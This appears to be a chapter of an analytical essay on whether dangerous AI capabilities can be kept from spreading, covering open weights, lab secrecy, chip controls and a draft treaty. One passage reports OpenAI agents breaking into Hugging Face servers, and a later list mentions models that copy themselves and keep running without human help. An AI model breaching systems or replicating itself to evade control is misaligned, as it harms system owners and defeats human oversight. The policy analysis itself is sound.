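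AI companies have also called for preparation. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 100 other signatories warned that little time remained before a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, and urged AI companies to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Anthropic's 2026 scheme, Project Glasswing, gives selected defenders early access to a withheld model. Kapoor and Narayanan call the scheme important but insufficient.

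A buffer is useful only if society can finish preparing before it ends. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, but replacing a hospital's old equipment or developing a universal flu vaccine takes far longer. Toner says her strategy may fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking, and if several new threats arrived within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

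### Whether openness helps defenders

Toner's plan gives defenders a capability before attackers have it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026, argues that defenders also gain when everyone can download the models. More than 70 technology companies soon signed it, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

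The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and simulate attacks. They add that intruders can breach closed models too, that these models may fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial stake in this. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and other companies would like to rent fewer closed models.

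They could also point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company turned to open-weight models instead, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that it used a Chinese one. The incident is good evidence that defenders need models that don't refuse security work, but weaker evidence that those models need open weights, because closed-model companies could lift the restrictions for defenders whose identities they have verified.

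Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had a deeper objection to leaving that choice to the companies. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that anyone with the full model has far more power than people who can use it only through a restricted service. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he warned, a licensing system would give that advantage to a few companies and to anyone who robbed, bribed or took over those companies. He preferred to trust the public, reasoning that most people aren't malicious and that society would be safer if all its experts could study threats with the best tools. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and to secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He admitted that securing every such machine would be a big job, but thought it much smaller and less invasive than restricting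 the world's computers.

Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers depends on the danger. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that matter. It followed OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing the full weights of its language model GPT-2. Critics of the delay had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker and later publish it. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the weights was futile.

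Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but not make it. Publishing code and weights extends that zone to people with less skill or money. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders learn anything new from publication, how many more people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

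Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because attackers can often find the flaw themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to millions of machines. Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge in the 1960s would have helped a country build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters.

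Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like the locks. AI can imitate people, so many of the weaknesses it exploits are ordinary social habits. In one case criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI output helps only up to a point, because attackers can test their output against it and keep whatever gets through. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

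Since then, models have become able to find software flaws themselves, and the old argument for disclosure applies more directly to such flaws. But a flaw in a hospital's ageing equipment may be closer to the master-key case, because someone may have to replace the equipment by hand.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to do. If each of 20 groups publishes because it expects the other 19 to, D spreads even though all 20 might have preferred to withhold it.

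### Harms without a good defence

The main objection to preparing for D is that some harms may have no adequate defence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, raised it in a reply to the July letter. He worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving defenders the same model would not help, because a model can't manufacture and distribute billions of vaccine doses. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but he doesn't want to ban open-weight models.

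Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a version of this argument. They write that because information about biological weapons is available online, governments should restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which works whether or not the attacker uses AI. In a later essay, they add that attackers also need tacit know-how. The two sides therefore disagree more about biology than about AI. If a pandemic weapon requires materials that suppliers can screen and skills that people can't learn from a model, screening might be enough. If Amodei is right about the materials, screening fails, and society would have to rely on defences that work against many diseases, such as masks, ventilation and broad-spectrum drugs. Governments could start on those now, but they might not be enough.

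Companies that release weights also give up the power to cut users off. Anthropic used that power in 2026 to ban the accounts of people it found had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, CBS News reported.

Toner leaves AI beyond human control out of her argument, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools and none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they think the defences they recommend against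 human attackers would also protect against a misbehaving AI.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this, predicting that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself and overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The two camps still agree, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas. Much of their dispute is about whether such a system will arrive soon.

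In a reply to Amodei, the programmer who writes as antirez says that AI may soon be very dangerous, but he expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory that is testing a new model. He therefore considers open weights the mildest of the risks. The break-in at Hugging Face gives his prediction some support. But even if he is right about where trouble will start, a dangerous model that a laboratory had learned to handle could still do harm after somebody published it.

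Narayanan and Kapoor admit that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to support such releases cautiously for now and be ready to change course. This advice is sensible for laws and budgets, which governments can revise, but it works less well for model weights because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### Whether anyone can stop D, and whether anyone should

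People who hold this view often argue both that nobody can stop D from spreading and that nobody should try. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because a restriction that leaks so much that everyone gets D can't concentrate power in a few companies. Howard avoids the contradiction by describing a partial leak, in which thieves, governments and rich companies get the full model and the law-abiding public doesn't. That could well happen, but such a restriction would also keep D from criminals who are too poor or unskilled to steal it, which is part of what supporters of restriction want.

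The claim that nobody can stop D would be doubtful if open-weight models took many years to match dangerous capabilities, or if well-funded outsiders repeatedly tried and failed to rebuild a withheld system. A delay of a few months would support the claim, but it wouldn't make withholding pointless, since Toner's strategy depends on such delays.

The claim that nobody should stop D would be weaker if attackers used open models to do serious damage that defenders with the same models couldn't prevent. It would also be weaker if trials showed that models could guide novices through making a pathogen from ordinary supplies, or if vetted defenders benefited as much from closed models as from open ones. The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence either way, because earlier models may have been too weak to cause one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, which proposes opening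 models only as far as their developers can demonstrate safety, also warns against treating the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety.

Governments could also undermine the view by failing to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions on AI.

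## The view that the last steps can still be kept secret

The case for preparation assumes that dangerous AI software will spread. Some people who worry about espionage think companies can still prevent this, at least for a few years. They accept that nobody can make the transformer secret again, but they think companies can still guard the further steps that dangerous software requires.

### Guarding the recipe from China

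Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this view most forcefully in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI might be only three or four years away and feared that the Chinese government would steal it.

A thief could take a model's weights or the algorithmic secrets used to build it, and Aschenbrenner considered protecting the secrets more urgent. Stealing the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 would not have helped China much without those secrets. Protecting weights would become critical once a model could do AI research, because whoever stole it could use it to develop its successor. But companies were already working out the algorithms needed to build such a model.

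He believed the decisive insights were still to come. Developers were running short of data, so he expected larger clusters of chips to stop producing better models until somebody found a new method, perhaps training by trial and error or on data generated by models. A country without the new method would be stuck however many chips it had. He also expected the method to go unpublished. He argued that open models were good in 2024 because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. The leading companies had since stopped doing so, and universities were contributing little.

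Aschenbrenner thought these secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power. He estimated that better algorithms save half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes about 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times less compute each year. A group whose methods are *t* years out of date therefore needs 10^(*t*/2) times as much compute as the leader, which is 10 times as much at two years behind and 100 times at four. So his valuation assumes that secrets hold for two to four years. For comparison, he guessed that American export controls had raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, roughly what one year of secrets would be worth.

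In 2024 thousands of people at the leading AI companies could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens at any one company needed the details of a given breakthrough, and that the company could vet those people, separate them from the rest and monitor them. He cited quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their firm's. The comparison seems too favorable to AI companies, because a trading firm doesn't sell the public access to its strategy.

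Aschenbrenner also gives an example from physics. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite wrongly. German physicists had no published figure to check his against, and they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner writes that this doomed the German bomb effort, which is a lot to attribute to one measurement. But the episode suggests that withholding results can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected, even though the lack of published work on fission alerted Flerov in the Soviet Union.

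Aschenbrenner did not expect the secrets to last forever. He wanted a lead of one or two years, which would let the leader spend, say, an extra six months on safety research. He thought a lead of one or two months would leave no time for that.

The first big test of his view went against it. He had named reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as a likely source of the next breakthrough, and OpenAI's o1 was such a breakthrough. Keeping its method secret gave OpenAI only four months before DeepSeek and Moonshot described their own methods. On the trend he uses, a four-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute. He could reply that OpenAI never adopted the security he was asking for, but it isn't clear that better security would have helped, since anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned at length before answering.

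### Keeping models from terrorists

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a less demanding security standard in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They want companies to guard weights and research ideas well enough to stop well-funded terrorist groups, and employees who might release a model because they believe technology should be free. Information security is one part of their nonproliferation policy, along with control of chips and safeguards on publicly offered models.

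They consider security against a superpower implausible, so they don't propose to stop China. They write that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would drive them abroad, and the rest would have to move to an isolated site. A rival power might also sabotage such a project.

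Hendrycks and his co-authors think publishing a model's weights may be far worse than a superpower stealing them, since terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. They suggest an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They describe nonproliferation as a way to buy time to build resilience, a view close to Toner's.

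Unlike Aschenbrenner's plan, theirs can still work after a Chinese theft. But if a Chinese company builds or steals D and then publishes the weights, terrorists get D as well. The plan therefore depends heavily on the agreement about publication, and several Chinese companies regularly release their weights.

### What companies already withhold

Secrecy is fairly recent in AI research. In 2018 *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 researchers, suggested that the field consider assessing risks before publication and sharing some results only with selected people. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages the following year. The debate then was mainly about whether researchers should withhold work for the public's sake, but commercial competition has probably been a bigger reason for secrecy since. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training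 data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Vaswani and colleagues had published all of these details for the transformer.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the version linked from Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One of the scientists could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. On Aschenbrenner's trend, a six-month embargo is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much compute.

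DeepMind was also reluctant to release results that made Google's own models look bad. It held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models too, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This secrecy probably does little to contain D, and it hides flaws from the people who might fix them. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies, not just Google, keeping private what they might once have shared, which slows how ideas spread across the field.

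Anthropic gave a more explicit reason for secrecy in November 2026. It had let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine internal data and interview staff for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR struggled to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered.

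Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and he accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. But it had both commercial and safety reasons to remove the same passages, so an outsider can't tell which were decisive.

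### How secrets get out

The most thorough catalogue of leaks is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). They listed 44 ways to obtain an insight without permission and asked experts how feasible each would be. The experts worried most about people, including staff who take bribes, job applicants planted by a rival, and employees who talk too much at conferences. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or careless former employees. These findings are expert opinions rather than counts of actual incidents, for which the public record is less complete.

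Staff moving between companies is the best documented way secrets could leak. Fortune (2026), citing the research firm Zeki, reports that 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as closely connected, with rivals investing in each other and hiring from the same small pool of people. None of this shows what the leavers told their new employers. Some companies have sued, and *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes allegations that employees took model-related secrets in their last days and went straight to a competitor. Researchers can also pass on what they remember, such as which experiments failed, without taking any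 files.

Outsiders can also learn from the product itself. The best evidence is Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories distilled its models, which would have given them some of the models' abilities but not necessarily the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may also be able to infer part of a model's design from its outputs, test scores and response times. They cite reasoning models as an idea that others could easily notice and reverse-engineer. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

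There are fewer public cases of theft by insiders, but one is documented in detail. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI files for use in China. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quotes, the engineer pasted material into Apple Notes on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not detect this immediately, although it probably had the best security of any AI developer.

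Aschenbrenner worries most about espionage by foreign intelligence services, the route with the least public evidence in AI. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but Andreessen presented this as an assumption. The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because a competent service would try to leave no trace.

### Why an idea is harder to hold than a file

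A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. If the company lets no more than one megabyte a second leave its servers, copying the file out takes about 23 days, and security staff have that long to notice. The company can also keep the file in only a few places and give almost nobody direct access to it.

An insight may be short enough to state in a sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the attention mechanism central to the transformer is compact enough to leak through a chance remark at a party, and they see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Researchers also have to discuss an insight to use it, so it ends up in code, slides, chat messages and many people's heads. The RAND report therefore recommends compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it.

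A rough calculation shows what this could achieve. Suppose that each person who knows an insight has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of passing it on. If 2,000 people know it, leaks occur at a rate of 2 per year, and if 30 people know it, at a rate of 0.03. Suppose also that rivals would rediscover the insight at a rate of 1 per year. The rates add up, as in the earlier example of routes to a substitute, so the average time before outsiders have it is

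1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 4 months with 2,000 people, and
1 / (1 + 0.03) ≈ 11.7 months with 30.

The figures are invented, but cutting the number of people almost triples how long the secret lasts. Further cuts add almost nothing, because even perfect secrecy can't delay rediscovery, which takes a year on average. For the secret to last the two to four years that Aschenbrenner's valuation requires, rediscovery would have to take much longer. It sometimes does, as GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography shows.

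A short lead may become more valuable as research speeds up. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, which estimates how much more company insiders know than outsiders, notes that two months of information could represent far more progress when AI is developing very rapidly. But faster research would presumably also help rivals rediscover what was kept secret.

For a defender, insights have one advantage over weights. Someone who steals weights can run the model straight away, but someone who steals a training recipe still needs chips, data and engineers. This protects a secret about how to train a huge model from scratch, at least against a small group. It gives much less protection if D is a cheap modification of an open-weight model, because the idea may then be the only thing the group lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques applied after the main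 training run could let small teams, or even individuals, get much more out of models that are already public.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check a company's claims. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could not have known how close the estimate was to two, and it is hard to see how knowing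 that would have helped a rival train a better model.

The usual reply is to give a few trusted outsiders access. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* calls for more oversight of companies' private models while still protecting them from competitors and hackers. METR's work suggests that this is possible, since METR reached and published its own conclusion. However, Anthropic decided what METR could see and print, and METR's only recourse was to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. An inspector with a legal right to the evidence would answer the objection better than one the company invites.

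Strict security also slows down the people working under it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against states would greatly slow safety research along with all other work. At the highest of RAND's security levels, staff might work in isolated buildings and face limits on travel, remote work and whom they talk to. Aschenbrenner answers that a country is better off keeping its secrets and working at 90% speed than working at full speed with no lead. That is right if the slowdown is only 10% and the alternative is losing everything at once, but he doesn't establish either condition. The measures also take years to build. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a task force of around 40 people that aims to make the highest level of security available to American laboratories within three years.

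Secrecy can also concentrate power. If only one company knows how to build D, it may prefer to use D itself, since selling access would give competitors the same tool. Aschenbrenner proposes government help to fix weak security, which would move some of that power to the state without spreading it more widely. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly avoid the problem because they accept that several great powers will have capable AI. But the citizens of those powers would still depend on courts, legislatures and inspectors to learn what their government was doing with AI.

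Better security might speed up the race to build D, because companies have more reason to pay for training a model that rivals can't steal. Peter Jordan, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a world in which anyone can steal any model. Few would pay to train one, because it would give them no advantage. This is a good point about the extreme case, but companies are already spending enormous sums with security that probably wouldn't stop a determined state, so the incentive is evidently strong enough without better security. Aschenbrenner thinks leaks make the race more dangerous, because rivals who are only weeks apart can't risk stopping for safety work.

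His argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious. Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, ETV Bharat reports. In the same weeks, METR was gathering evidence that Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as before.

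## The view that chips and research must be restricted together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that a company can keep its secrets, use its lead cautiously and still fail to prevent D, because somebody less careful will eventually catch up. By D he means an AI far more capable than people. He thinks that anyone who builds it with anything like present methods will lose control of it, and that everyone will then die. Chips are everywhere, he writes, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If the leader stops, or builds only something weak and safe, the others will carry on.

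The figures of two years and five followers are guesses, but people who want society to prepare for D start from much the same premise. They conclude that governments should make D less harmful. Yudkowsky can't draw that conclusion, because he thinks nobody would survive D.

In 2022 he argued that even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the problem, since better chips and algorithms would put D within reach of weaker and weaker groups. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, but he saw no prospect of it. He thought the first careful developer would have to use its own AI to stop everyone else, for example by destroying the world's AI chips, though he gave this example to show the scale of the task, not as a plan. He and others at MIRI have since proposed such a halt as policy.

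Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the fullest version of this view, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that the halt has to be global. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next group would probably catch up in a couple of years. The earlier waiting-time model gave a similar delay for a single holdout among 20 groups.

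### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom generalizes the argument, starting from an alternative history. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom supposes that a bomb had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he would have had to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would listen unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he got the American government to ban nuclear physics, students who had lost their field would try to guess what the danger was, and some would work it out and tell their friends. An opponent of the ban might publish it on principle. Even if nothing leaked, scientists abroad would eventually discover it. The government could try to ban the materials instead, but glass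 and metal are everywhere.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

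1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things.
2. States have no reliable way to solve global problems together.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

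If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, most of the usual remedies are too weak. Censorship is at best temporary, since others can rediscover what the censor hides. Restricting materials works well when they are scarce but hardly at all when they are common. Bostrom argues that the general solution would require much stronger global governance and policing good enough to catch almost anyone preparing mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a collar of cameras and microphones that computers monitor. He says almost nothing about the downsides of such a system because he considers them already well known, so his paper is not enough to decide whether anyone should build it.

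Bostrom recommends discouraging research into enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes bombs easier to build. The case for restricting AI research is similar. As long as dangerous AI software requires thousands of specialised chips, governments can control access to those scarce chips, but each more efficient algorithm brings the software closer to needing only ordinary hardware.

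### What makes chips controllable

Chips were the strongest candidate in the earlier test of what people can still sequester. Sastry and colleagues describe how few companies make them. In 2024 one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Scher and colleagues add that two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need, although China is building its own supply chain.

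Large clusters are also hard to hide. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws

(20,000 / 8) × 10.2 kW ≈ 25 megawatts

before anyone turns on the cooling. That is roughly the consumption of 20,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

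Whoever has the chips can also cut off anyone using them. An owner who notices that a hacker has broken into a cluster can end the hacker's access, but can't take back model weights that a thief has copied.

Chip controls still have limits. Finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing, and Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models may be dangerous without needing much computing power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy, so their version of chip control would miss such models.

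### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition under an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. A technical body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The treaty limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model:

| Training compute | What the treaty requires | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
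| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | More than 2 years |

American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in the middle band in writing, after checking that its code used only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them open-weight. Nobody can stop people from running the open-weight models, but the treaty would stop people from making large improvements to them.

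The times in the last column explain another rule. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. At half its top speed, a set of exactly 16 performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a run of 10²² FLOP takes

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days.

A run of 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long. Someone with an unmonitored set of chips could therefore cross the lower threshold, but would need to run them for two years without interruption to reach the upper one.

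Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent large training runs by allowing only slow cables. Scher and colleagues think chips with secure built-in monitoring are two to five years of research away. Such chips would reduce the need for resident inspectors. The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against countries that didn't join. In *The Closing Window*, a paper that builds on the treaty, Barnett (2026) accepts that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases.

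### Why the treaty also covers research

Limits on chips become less effective if algorithms keep improving. Suppose, for illustration, that D takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods. An unmonitored set of 16 H100s would need 200 years to train it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. After five years at that rate, D would take 3⁵ = 243 times less compute, and the same 16 chips could train it in ten months. Barnett cites other estimates as high as sixtyfold a year. After two years at that rate, the chips could train D in three weeks.

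As AI methods improve, a government could keep lowering the permitted number of chips, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. Another jump like the transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of ordinary progress, could also undermine the treaty with little warning. Restricting research alone would fail too, because companies could buy more chips and scale up the methods they already have.

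In the earlier table of waiting times, deterring most of the effort added far more delay when the chance of success stayed constant than when it tripled every year. Restricting research and chips together is an attempt to keep that chance constant.

Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop;
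- ways to spread training across many small sites, or otherwise evade the limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide.

Officials would sort this research into work that may continue under monitoring and work that must stop. States would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

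Restricting research has some precedent. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. The constitutionality of this rule is unsettled, and a ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

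Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a ban in *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. But because most people avoid serious crimes, they estimate that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

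The 99.9% figure has no stated source. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000, so the remaining 0.1% would be between 5 and 70 people. That isn't obviously safe, since three physicists were enough to design a bomb at Livermore. However, the physicists had salaries and a laboratory's support, while the remaining AI researchers would have no legal employer and no large cluster. The claim about corporations is easier to believe, because a company has to recruit staff and raise money in the open. The argument is weakest for governments, because their own police won't deter them.

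### Checking that the research has stopped

If the United States and China both gave up AI research, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. In his paper on verification, Scher lists 28 measures that might reassure them. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, and five for checking what known chips are doing. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

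Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers people who report financial crimes 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. At declared organisations, an AI could read all the code and report only apparent violations. This would protect trade secrets as long as nobody could fool the AI or tamper with it.

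One of the more promising measures is to have inspectors check the code of every big training run for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This takes advantage of the shortage of chips. A small secret laboratory might discover a better training method, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and the large clusters would be monitored. Inspections would not catch the laboratory, but they would make its discovery much less useful.

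Scher guesses that an enforced ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the five years in the example above would become 50 to 500, but the real delay would surely be shorter. The remaining work would be concentrated among the most determined groups and those best able to hide, and about half of recent algorithmic advances took so little computing power to develop that nobody could reliably detect similar work.

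Scher calls his figure speculative. He thinks the hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors don't know exists. At present a secret project also needs skilled people, and somebody might notice if they disappeared from public life. Inspectors will lose that clue once AI can do the research.

### How governments could lose the option

Governments may not want such a treaty now but might want one later. Barnett asks what could make it impossible by then. He describes 15 developments and rates how hard each would be to undo. Four are reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies, and six are difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse:

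- continued progress in algorithms;
- new ways of building AI, including methods that make a model more capable by running it for longer;
- the development of a catastrophically dangerous model;
- the release of such a model;
- the release of a model that can copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

Most of these follow from the fact that software is easy to copy, but the third may seem surprising. A company that regretted training a dangerous model could presumably delete it, but Barnett argues that it couldn't prove it had done so. Training a large model involves many copies on different chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. The largest open-weight models are only about a terabyte each, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Even with tamper-proof records, the developer might have extracted the weights by measuring the hardware while it ran. Rival governments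 would have to assume that a copy survived.

They would then have to control the running of models as well as their training. A finished model needs so few chips that inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of chips than the treaty covers. Barnett therefore wants to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. No one knows how to verify that a country has destroyed a model's weights, as an arms inspector can when a country dismantles a missile.

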